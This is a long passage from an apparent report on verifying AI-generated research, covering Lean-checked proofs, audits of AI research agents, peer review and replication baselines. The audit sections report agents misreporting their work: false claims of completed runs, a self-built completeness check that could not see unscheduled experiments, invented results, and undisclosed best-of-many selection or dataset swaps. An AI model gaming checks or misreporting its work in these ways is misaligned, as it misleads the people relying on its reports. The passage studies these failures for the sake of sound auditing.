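Both arguments break *F* into waves and add up their contributions. Reversing *N* can enlarge a wave of frequency *k* by a factor of about *k*, while each extra bounded derivative of *F* lowers the limit on that wave by about the same factor. Four extra derivatives therefore divide the limit by about *k*⁴ and reversing *N* multiplies it by about *k*, so each wave contributes at most about 1/*k*³. There are roughly *k* waves near each frequency *k*, so the total is at most about the sum of 1/*k*², which is finite. The Lean code relies on an auxiliary result in which each wave contributes at most about 1/*k*⁴, which requires a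 fifth extra derivative.

The Lean bound is weaker than the paper's. If the first six derivatives of *F* are small and the seventh is very large, the paper's bound usefully limits the first two derivatives of the recovered function, but the Lean bound barely limits them. Bastounis and colleagues also found a bound on the effect of pressure that the Lean code replaces with a different one, reached by a different argument.

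Neither mismatch casts doubt on the main theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof establishes it, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Four derivatives appear to be enough by the counting above, but the kernel hasn't checked that. A mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in other work has to examine the written argument rather than rely on the code, and the same may be true of other lemmas in the paper. The Lean proof also can't count toward the track record of OpenAI's *written* proofs, because it uses a different argument.

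OpenAI's announcement predates this criticism. Bastounis and colleagues quote the company's description of the code as containing formalisations of the "results" in the paper. That description is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, even though the proofs differ, but not if it includes every lemma.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They prove that the general task is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do that in every case. These are worst-case results, so people can still prove that many particular programs stop, and they can still compare a particular paper with its code. Bastounis and colleagues did this for two passages and describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming.

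### Checking the statement without following the proof

OpenAI's proof that a quantum Yang–Mills theory exists is a clearer example of the split between checking a formal statement and checking its proof. Yang–Mills theories are the equations behind the standard account of the forces between subatomic particles. Five physicists checked that the formal statement matched the problem but didn't claim to understand the 1,147-page text. This was a sensible use of their time, because the kernel can check a proof but not whether its definition of a quantum field theory is the one physicists mean.

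Their task was also harder than it would be for Goldbach's conjecture, which anyone can state in a sentence. A theorem that a quantum field theory "exists" must list the properties the theory needs to have, and omitting one could make the theorem much easier to prove. The assurance therefore depends on how well the physicists read that list. An existence proof also leaves open the other half of the Millennium Prize problem, which is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

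Anyone checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has an advantage, because other people formalised the statement before any proof appeared. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal version that is now part of Mathlib. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The exclusion of 1 looks odd to a number theorist, since the function has no value there, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one.

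On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof he had developed with Claude, made up of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. Reports conflict about whether anyone outside the company has verified it, mostly because they were written on different days. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) correctly described the proof as not yet independently verified. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof, and answered each of Buzzard's questions.

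| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical |
| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted the proof |

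Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The checkers also ran on an exported file that contains only the proof. This matters because Lean source files can run code while they compile, and malicious code could in principle interfere with the check.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT organised further tests. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on an isolated machine exactly reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof, and that the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

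So by December 2026 people outside Anthropic had verified both the statement and the proof of the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a generalised version, which concerns a wider family of functions, but the communities' certificate doesn't cover it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so the lack of a prize isn't evidence against the proof.

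### Manuscripts without formal proofs

The mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 are much more mixed. Buzzard counts 722 papers, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code, which leaves nearly 400 without any. OpenAI has since retracted three of those because of a sign error. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, gives the total as 719, which may be the number left after the retractions.

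Three retractions out of nearly 400 papers are less than 1 per cent, but this is an error rate only if somebody has checked all the papers or a random sample. To believe one of these papers, a reader has to rely on the generator's record or find an expert to check the argument. If OpenAI tried to formalise all the papers and failed with some, the ones without code are also more likely to be wrong than the rest.

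The other 325 or so papers aren't automatically reliable. Buzzard notes that nobody has yet systematically run the necessary tests on them. Their code may prove something weaker than the papers claim, as in Lemma 8.6, or cover only part of the argument. Most of the tests that dozens of people ran on the Riemann proof take little work compared with refereeing a paper, since a program can compile the code, list the axioms and run a second kernel. Comparing hundreds of formal statements with the claims in the papers would take much longer.

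### How far formal proof reaches beyond mathematics

The method extends most easily to software, because a program is already a formal object. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used other tools to translate cryptographic code from the language Rust into Lean, then had AI systems write proofs that the code meets its specification. The kernel checks every proof, so having AI systems write them doesn't let bad ones through. Users still have to trust that the translation preserves what the Rust code does and that the specification describes the right behavior.

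Users also need to know how much of a system the proofs cover. In October 2025 the company Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, which produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, writes that the work established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system. A user who heard only that the system was "formally verified" could have expected the proofs to cover much more of it.

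In the natural sciences, formal proof can check the steps from premises to a conclusion, but not the premises. A biologist could ask Claude to prove that its search program finds every row of DNA repeats that fits a stated definition. The proof would rule out one source of error across 200,000 genes, but it wouldn't show that the sequences in the database are accurate, that the definition captures what matters biologically, or that the repeats do anything. In Goldman's terms, the proof would make the analysis conditionally reliable, and laboratory work would still be needed to establish these other points.

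The Navier–Stokes result has the same limit. OpenAI points out that no real fluid can move infinitely fast. The theorem therefore describes a point at which the equations stop being a good model of a fluid, because they treat it as continuous and ignore its molecules. An engineer who wants to know whether the breakdown matters for any actual flow needs measurements, which checking the proof in Lean can't provide.

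### Knowledge without understanding

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct", but added that no human understands it yet. The Fields medallist James Maynard was excited that the problem had been solved but found the result "slightly unsatisfying". Anthropic's Levent Alpöge hasn't mastered all of the proof himself. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he presented a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. This raises the question of whether mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

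There is a strong case that the checks justify belief in the theorem. Someone who accepts the theorem because of them has a belief from a highly reliable process, and also has good evidence that the process is reliable, which BonJour demanded. The belief also seems to meet Pritchard's safety requirement, because it could be false only if several programs, written by different people in different languages, had all accepted the same false proof. Even Duede allowed scientists to rely on an instrument that carries out a mathematical procedure if they know its principles. Anyone can study the rules the kernel applies, even though nobody can follow how Claude found the proof.

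One objection to computer-checked proofs is that a proof should let a person see *why* a theorem is true. On this view, someone who relies on Lean has only the kind of evidence that a physicist gets from a well-tested instrument. Their belief in the theorem then depends partly on whether the hardware worked and whether the programmers made mistakes.

Mathematicians already rely on proofs they haven't checked themselves. They use theorems from other fields without reading the proofs, and they depend on referees who sometimes err. After four years, twelve referees for a leading journal said they were 99 per cent certain of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. This didn't satisfy Hales, who spent 2003 to 2014 having a computer check the proof. If the referees' judgment was enough to give people knowledge, it would be strange to deny that the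 computer's much stronger evidence was too.

Peter Scholze's experience falls between the two cases. In 2020 he asked Lean's users to verify one of his theorems because, after a year of obsessing over the proof, he still had small doubts. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified it without fully understanding it. But Scholze already understood its main ideas and could explain why it mattered. The Riemann proof lacks such an explanation, so it seems most natural to say that mathematicians know the hypothesis is true but don't yet understand why.

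Understanding a proof also helps reliability, because it gives people a second chance to catch a mistake in the statement. A reader of the mistaken version of Goldbach's conjecture would notice at once that its proof never uses any fact about primes, and would go back to look at the statement. Nobody would notice this in a proof of 17 million lines. When no one can follow a proof, the people who check the statement need to be more careful, especially if nobody had formalised the problem before.

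AI-generated proofs may be hard to learn from in their current form. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib. Proving a repeated piece once and reusing it can shorten a proof. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73 per cent of the shortening available to them this way, and OpenAI's only 31 per cent. Intermediate claims normally help a reader by dividing an argument into parts, but they lengthened 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13 per cent of Mathlib's. The proofs are no less valid for this, but they take more work to turn into an explanation. Alpöge says he hopes to simplify his own and explain it himself.

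## Expert audits of research done by AI

Most research done by AI doesn't come with a proof that a program can check. A report on brain chemistry or machine learning combines calculations, references and interpretations, and someone who knows the field has to judge them. Several groups audited such reports in 2025 and 2026. Some auditors checked whether individual statements were true, others whether a paper honestly described the work behind it, and others whether the research was good enough to publish. A paper can do well on one of these checks and badly on the others.

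### Kosmos, statement by statement

Edison Scientific's audit of Kosmos, its system for analysing datasets, checked whether individual statements were true. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports that they called representative. Some statements came from data analysis, some came from published papers, and some were syntheses that interpreted the two together. Scientists then tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. They didn't see Kosmos's code or citations, so a mistake in the code couldn't simply carry over into their verdicts.

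The published percentages fit the counts in this table. The intervals treat the statements as independent.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 73% to 94% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 63% to 94% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 34% to 80% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 70% to 87% |

Syntheses did worst, and they are usually what a reader wants from a report. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. But 19 statements are too few to tell whether its syntheses are mostly right or mostly wrong.

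The overall figure is also less certain than it looks. If the 102 statements were independent, its margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, but they come from only three reports, about 34 from each. A correlation of just 0.1 between statements in the same report would reduce the effective sample size to 102/4.3, or about 24, and widen the margin to about 16 points. Three reports are too few to estimate this correlation well, and the margin of error doesn't account for any bias from the developers choosing the reports themselves.

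Judges could at first answer that they were unsure. The developers reviewed those answers and, where a statement was unclear or incomplete, clarified it and asked for a firm verdict. Scientists who read a Kosmos report have only the original wording, so the audit may slightly overstate the system's reliability.

A Kosmos report typically describes three or four discoveries, each resting on about 25 claims. At 79 per cent accuracy, about five of the 25 would be wrong. That accuracy is good enough for finding leads, which is roughly how the developers present the system, but too low for a scientist to accept a whole discovery on that basis.

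Mitchener and colleagues also asked Kosmos's data-analysis agent to retest a discovery about ageing neurons. The agent supported the claim in all five attempts on the original data, but this adds little evidence because the prompt stated the claim and the same kind of agent had produced it. The agent also supported the claim in five attempts on another group's data, which is better evidence because the new data could have contradicted the claim.

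### Open questions, graded by people who had studied them

A report can contain only true statements and still not answer its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving unfamiliar data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question.

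The agents handled all the engineering except for one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The graders still rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. The problems began when the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped the ones that failed. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

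Feedback didn't save either project. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later named, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Although the papers were rejected, Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final drafts. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the agent in charge caught each case. This is a small example of a workflow being more reliable than the agents that generate its results. The workflow was weakest at deciding what the experiments showed, which is also where Kosmos did worst.

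Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written both. They may also have favoured their own approach to the question. But they had spent months on these questions and could recognise a poor answer more easily than an ordinary reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, so the failures don't seem specific to one model, though newer models may do better.

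### Numbers from the wrong experiment

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that included newer models. Nine agents each wrote one follow-up to each of 15 scientific papers, in directions that scientists behind the papers had proposed. GPT-6 Astra then judged the 135 submissions against their code and logs, using criteria that the scientists had helped to write. It failed 114 of them on integrity, and none met all the scientists' conditions.

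The strict pass mark explains part of that result. Each submission had about 18 integrity criteria on average and failed if it broke any of them. An agent that met each criterion 95 per cent of the time, independently, would fail on about 60 per cent of its papers. Astra met 97.8 per cent of the criteria, and 11 of its 15 papers passed. Claude Opus 5.5 met 90.4 per cent, and 4 passed. Opus 4.8 met 65.3 per cent, and none passed.

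Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments at two settings but scheduled some of them at only one. It then built its completeness check from the schedule instead of the plan, so the check could not detect that four planned experiments had never been scheduled, and it reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

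In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) estimated that 81 per cent of the unsupported numbers in the agents' papers were real values attached to the wrong result, not inventions. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by tracing each one back to the agents' files, and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right result, while 47 appeared in the files only as something else and 6 appeared nowhere. The 81 per cent estimate corrects for how they drew the sample.

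Some papers reported a standard deviation as an average, or attributed a result from the old method to the new one. One reported that a method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, but in the agent's files 1.57 was the number of seconds a step took.

Searching the files for a reported number won't catch such mistakes, because the number is there. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, a simple search accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers. They therefore built a checker that also compares descriptions. It finds every recorded value that rounds to the reported number, then scores the overlap between the words around the number in the paper and the words that label the recorded value:

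score = shared words / √(distinct words in both × words around the number)

The score is 4/√160 ≈ 0.32 when there are 4 shared words, 16 distinct words in total and 10 around the number. The checker repeats the search with ten nearby numbers chosen to be wrong. It certifies the reported number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of all ten. An entropy of 0.8749 bits passed because it matched a result labelled as an entropy in bits. A result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker didn't certify it.

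The checker certified 78 of the 158 traceable numbers and 7 of the 53 unsupported ones. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognised about 95 per cent of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. The two work best together. Among 129 numbers that nobody had used to tune the methods, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. Most numbers that the checker doesn't certify are still traceable, so a failed check is a reason to look further and not evidence of an error.

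These findings make the agents look less dishonest only about numbers. Lee and colleagues recorded false claims of completed work in 68 of the 135 submissions. Some discrepancies were modest but would still mislead a reader who relied on the paper. For example, one paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. A traceable number can also come from a badly designed experiment.

The number of failures also depends on which model is the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions again, it passed 12 on integrity, while Astra had passed 6. Nobody has established which judge is closer to a human expert. The agents' makers ranked in the same order under both judges, so the comparison between makers seems more reliable than the figure of 114 failures.

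### What peer reviewers can see

Several companies have cited peer-review acceptance as evidence that their systems do good research. In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers by The AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it, as it had agreed to beforehand. Autoscience announced workshop acceptances for its system Carl the same year. Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

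These acceptances show that an AI system can write a paper that specialists find plausible. They are weaker evidence that the results are true, because reviewers mostly judge the paper itself. NeurIPS, another leading conference, tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. If a system replaces a dataset without disclosing it, as The AI Scientist-v2 apparently did in Shah's test, the paper may contain no sign of the change.

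Peer review decisions also involve a lot of chance. Kirgis and colleagues recount two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A company can take advantage of this by submitting many papers. If each weak paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. If it announces only the accepted paper, readers cannot calculate its success rate.

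*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a survey of the evidence, describes BadScientist, a test in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of fabricated papers, depending on the configuration. The test involved no human conference, so this figure does not directly measure how human reviewers would perform. The survey also reports a study by Luo and colleagues of hidden methodological failures. Audits based only on the manuscript were right 53.7 per cent of the time on a balanced set of cases, hardly better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent when the audits also used the code and other records of the work.

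Reviewers find some kinds of error more easily than others. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well partly by raising many objections.

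The most informative review of AI-written papers gave reviewers the code and logs as well. It covered papers by FARS, an automated system that wrote 166 machine-learning papers in 417 hours, for about $1,120 each. FARS's developers published all of them. *FARS* (2026) reports 282 reviews of 140 of these papers by volunteer experts. The average rating was 3.17 on a scale where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. Fourteen of the 45 papers with one reviewer reached that threshold, but only 2 of the 95 with two or more reviewers did.

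The reviewers formally flagged integrity problems in 47 reviews, covering 39 papers. Papers had about two reviews each, so full agreement on those 39 would have produced nearly 80 flags. Reviewers evidently often missed or excused problems that a colleague flagged, even though they had access to the code. An AI reviewer was more lenient than the human reviewers, giving the FARS papers an average score of 5.00.

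The developers recruited the reviewers and let them choose which papers to read, and 26 papers went unread. These are weaknesses, but the developers published the whole output, including the poor papers, so this audit is much better evidence about a typical FARS paper than one accepted workshop paper is about a typical paper from The AI Scientist-v2.

### Alignment research

Experts have the least evidence to judge by in fields where nobody can observe the outcome that matters. Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, is one of these fields. Its researchers often want to know how a future system will behave when it is too capable for people to check its work.

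Automated research in this field uses a measurable substitute, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people who supervise a system more capable than themselves. Kirgis and colleagues describe one such project, the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, which Wen and colleagues presented in 2026. Its agents work in parallel to find better training methods, and each method is scored by how well the strong model performs afterwards. Wen and colleagues reported an improvement over a limited human comparison.

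This kind of scoring requires tasks on which someone can recognise good performance, but the experiment imitates a situation in which nobody can. A high score therefore doesn't establish whether the method still works on tasks that people can't grade, or whether a model would behave differently if it could tell that nobody was able to check. The research is ultimately meant to answer these questions.

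Searching for a high score can also make progress look greater than it is. Suppose 100 training methods are equally good, and chance shifts each measured score by about one point. The highest-scoring method will then look about 2.5 points better than it is. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case from Epoch AI's InnovationEval in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluator removed the selection. Testing the winning method once on fresh tasks would reveal this error, but it would not address the deeper problem of tasks that nobody can grade.

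The persona question that Kirgis and colleagues used also bears on alignment. To study it, the agent measured traits such as wordiness with a fixed list of words. Its AI reviewer asked how such a list could distinguish wordiness from a change of topic, and the human grader, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, called the measure weak and potentially circular. Researchers can calibrate a measure by training a model to have a known trait and checking whether the measure detects it, but a trait trained into a model on purpose may look different from one it acquired by accident.

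### Designing an audit for a new field

An auditor should start with a complete list of the reports that the system produced in a given period, including abandoned ones, and sample from it at random rather than let the developers or judges choose. Checking one or two claims from each of many reports is more informative than checking 34 claims from each of three reports.

Auditors need to estimate accuracy separately for each type of claim, and to check enough claims of each type to do so. If about 58 per cent of syntheses are accurate, an auditor needs roughly 94 independent ones for a margin of 10 percentage points, about five times as many as in the Kosmos audit. Auditors can sample syntheses more heavily than their share of the reports, then weight each type's accuracy by its actual share when calculating the overall figure. Suppose 60 per cent of claims are data analyses, 25 per cent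 come from the literature and 15 per cent are syntheses, with accuracies of 85, 82 and 58 per cent. The overall accuracy is 0.60 × 85 + 0.25 × 82 + 0.15 × 58, or about 80 per cent, whereas a plain average of the three rates would give 75 per cent.

Blinding is best done in two stages. In the first, the judge gets the claim and the raw data, but not the system's code, and tries to determine independently whether the claim is true. Mixing in claims by human researchers keeps the judge from knowing which came from an AI. In the second stage, after recording a verdict, the judge sees the code and logs and decides whether the report describes the work correctly. The Kosmos audit used something like the first stage and the FARS review something like the second. An audit needs both, because a claim can be true even if the reported experiment never took place, and an honestly reported experiment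 can support a false conclusion.

Two judges should assess each claim without consulting each other. Their raw agreement can be misleading if most claims are true. Judges who each call 90 per cent of claims accurate at random will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so perfect agreement scores 1. If two judges with those rates agree on 85 per cent of claims, kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17. The two labellers in a study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.89 on the 48 numbers they both labelled, though both also co-wrote the study.

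A second judge also helps to estimate how many errors nobody found. Suppose one judge finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second judge found half of the errors the first judge found, which suggests that the second judge's 15 are about half of all the errors. The total is then about 30, of which the judges found 25 and missed about five. This works only if they miss errors independently. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, as Litvak's omissions were for AI reviewers, the true number is higher. In a new field, the two judges should therefore have different backgrounds if possible, such as a virologist and a specialist in sequence analysis.

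Researchers can use claims known to be true or false to test expert judges and their tools. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a suitable design for testing a tool. Eight machine-learning researchers looked for inserted errors in one AI-written paper, and four of them, chosen at random, had help from an AI audit agent. Groups of four can reveal only a very large difference, but a larger trial could show whether such help is worthwhile.

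The published audit should give every verdict, the version of the system, and the number of runs that failed or were discarded. It should also count undecided claims separately. If judges support 80 claims out of 100, refute 10 and can't decide about 10, the accuracy is between 80 and 90 per cent, and readers should see both figures. Undecided claims will be common in a new field, and some of the most interesting claims will be among them. An auditor can keep a list of them and add verdicts as other scientists run the experiments that settle them.

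## Errors in the published literature, and surveys of researchers' trust

An audit might show that 80 per cent of an AI system's claims are accurate. Whether that is good enough depends partly on how often claims by human scientists hold up, because a researcher would otherwise rely on those. Several large projects have measured this by repeating published studies.

### How often human findings replicate

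In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported repeating 100 studies from three psychology journals. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues reported repeating 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology published its results in 2021. The largest effort, SCORE, was funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. Its teams repeated studies from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences and published their main results in 2026.

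| Project | Findings repeated | Replicated | Size of the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 97 with a significant original result | 35 (36%) | About half the original on average |
| Social science, 2018 | 21 | 13 (62%) | About half the original on average |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 112 | 51 (46%) | Median 85% smaller, for positive effects |
| SCORE, 2026 | 274 | 151 (55%) | Median correlation 0.10, originally 0.25 |

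In the cancer studies, a replication counted as successful if it met at least three of five criteria. The other three projects required a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. When SCORE's researchers applied thirteen criteria to their own data, the success rate ranged from 29 to 75 per cent depending on the criterion.

A replication rate can differ from the share of findings that are true, because a repeat study can miss a real effect or appear to find one by chance. If SCORE's repeat studies detected 80 per cent of real effects and gave a false success in 2.5 per cent of cases where there was no effect, then about 68 per cent of the original findings were true, by the formula for estimating a base rate from the share of claims that pass a check. If the studies detected 95 per cent of real effects, the figure is 57 per cent.

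These rates can't be compared directly with the 79 per cent accuracy in the audit of Kosmos, because a replication collects new data and the Kosmos audit mostly used existing data. They therefore don't show that the AI system is more reliable than social scientists. A closer comparison comes from another SCORE team, which reran the original analyses on the original data for 143 papers. The team got the published result exactly for about 54 per cent of the papers, and at least approximately for about 74 per cent. In the Kosmos audit, 85.5 per cent of statements from data analysis were judged accurate. This comparison slightly favours Kosmos, but the judges, fields and standards differed, and Kosmos's developers chose the three reports that were audited.

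Published findings have already been filtered, since researchers drop some results and referees reject others, so a fair comparison would use AI claims that have passed similar filters. The baseline also varies by field. SCORE's replication rates ranged from about 43 to 63 per cent across disciplines, and no such project has covered the genes of viruses that infect bacteria.

Many studies can't be repeated at all. The cancer biologists planned to repeat 193 experiments but completed only 50, largely because papers left out details that the original laboratories couldn't or wouldn't supply.

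Old errors can also make a correct AI system look wrong. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how the boiling points predicted by chemist Sebastian Pios's model kept disagreeing with a standard reference database. He assumed the model was wrong until he read the original papers and found that the mistakes were in the database.

### Errors in machine-learning papers

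Machine learning is the field where researchers have checked the most recent papers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from two leading conferences and a journal. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, and a second tried to remove false alarms. The average number of mistakes flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

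To test the checker, the researchers examined 316 of its flags and agreed with 263, or 83 per cent. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and it found 60 per cent of them. If those rates hold generally, the average 2025 NeurIPS paper contains about eight mistakes (5.9 × 0.83/0.60). But the researchers saw the checker's explanation for each flag they judged, which may have made them more likely to agree. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

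The rise in mistakes over time persisted in a check of only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices don't explain it. The rise is real only if the checker is equally accurate on old and new papers. It also doesn't show that AI caused the extra mistakes, although authors were starting to use language models during those years.

Most of the mistakes were minor. The checker flagged at least one in 99.2 per cent of all the papers, but it judged that only 30.8 per cent of the NeurIPS papers had one that might affect how a reader interprets the results. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. That would mislead a reader, but the method might still work, so error counts can't be converted into a share of false findings.

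SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, had AI agents examine all 168 papers chosen for talks at the 2026 ICML conference, under 1 per cent of submissions, and try to rerun the experiments. Among the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than 40 per cent of the claims for 34 papers and more than 80 per cent for only eight, according to the Chinese news report *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026).

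Those figures overstate the problem, because SAI counted a claim as unreproduced even if the agents never managed to run the experiment. Another Chinese account, 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), reports that the median paper had 28 to 30 per cent of its claims reproduced, or 42 to 50 per cent when SAI excluded experiments that didn't run, stopped early or needed more hardware. SAI estimated that a full rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median paper and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive. Some failures did suggest errors in the papers themselves. One paper promoted its method as training only 0.77 per cent of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31 per cent trained.

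According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 volunteers in a larger effort used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 ICML papers, and an automated judge assessed the results. The judge marked at least one claim as verified in 51 per cent of the papers and at least one as falsified or contested in 23 per cent. For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results. Hugging Face, the AI company that organised the effort, offered the first 750 applicants $20 of computing credit each, so many volunteers could probably afford only scaled-down versions of the experiments.

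Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, report that such verdicts can be wrong. The ICML organisers had to withdraw one finding that a paper was incorrect, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. In their own audit of 36 conference papers, Dong and colleagues first asked authors what their code could reproduce and under what conditions. An agent then checked 133 tables and figures and failed to reproduce 85. It judged that 68 of those failures called for no action by the authors, for instance because they had said that the data were private or that the full run would take too long. The audit could not determine whether those results were true.

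Reading code takes fewer resources than running it, and AI tools seem to do it fairly accurately. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, sampled 100 papers at random and found 609 discrepancies in the 87 that had code. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these and judged only two wrong and another ten trivial. The tool also tried to trace results to the code that produced them, and it succeeded with every result it tried in just 8 per cent of the papers.

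All this makes human-written machine-learning papers a mediocre baseline, but comparing AI-written papers with them requires care because a checker may share the blind spots of the model that wrote a paper. If it finds 60 per cent of the errors in human papers but only 40 per cent in papers by a similar model, it will count six and four when each set has ten, and the AI will wrongly seem more careful. Anyone making the comparison should first measure what share of errors the checker misses in each kind of paper.

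### Invented references

References are easier to check than results, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. A widely repeated figure of 147,000 invented references in 2025 comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, which holds journal articles. They searched for each title in large scholarly databases and then, if necessary, in Google Scholar.

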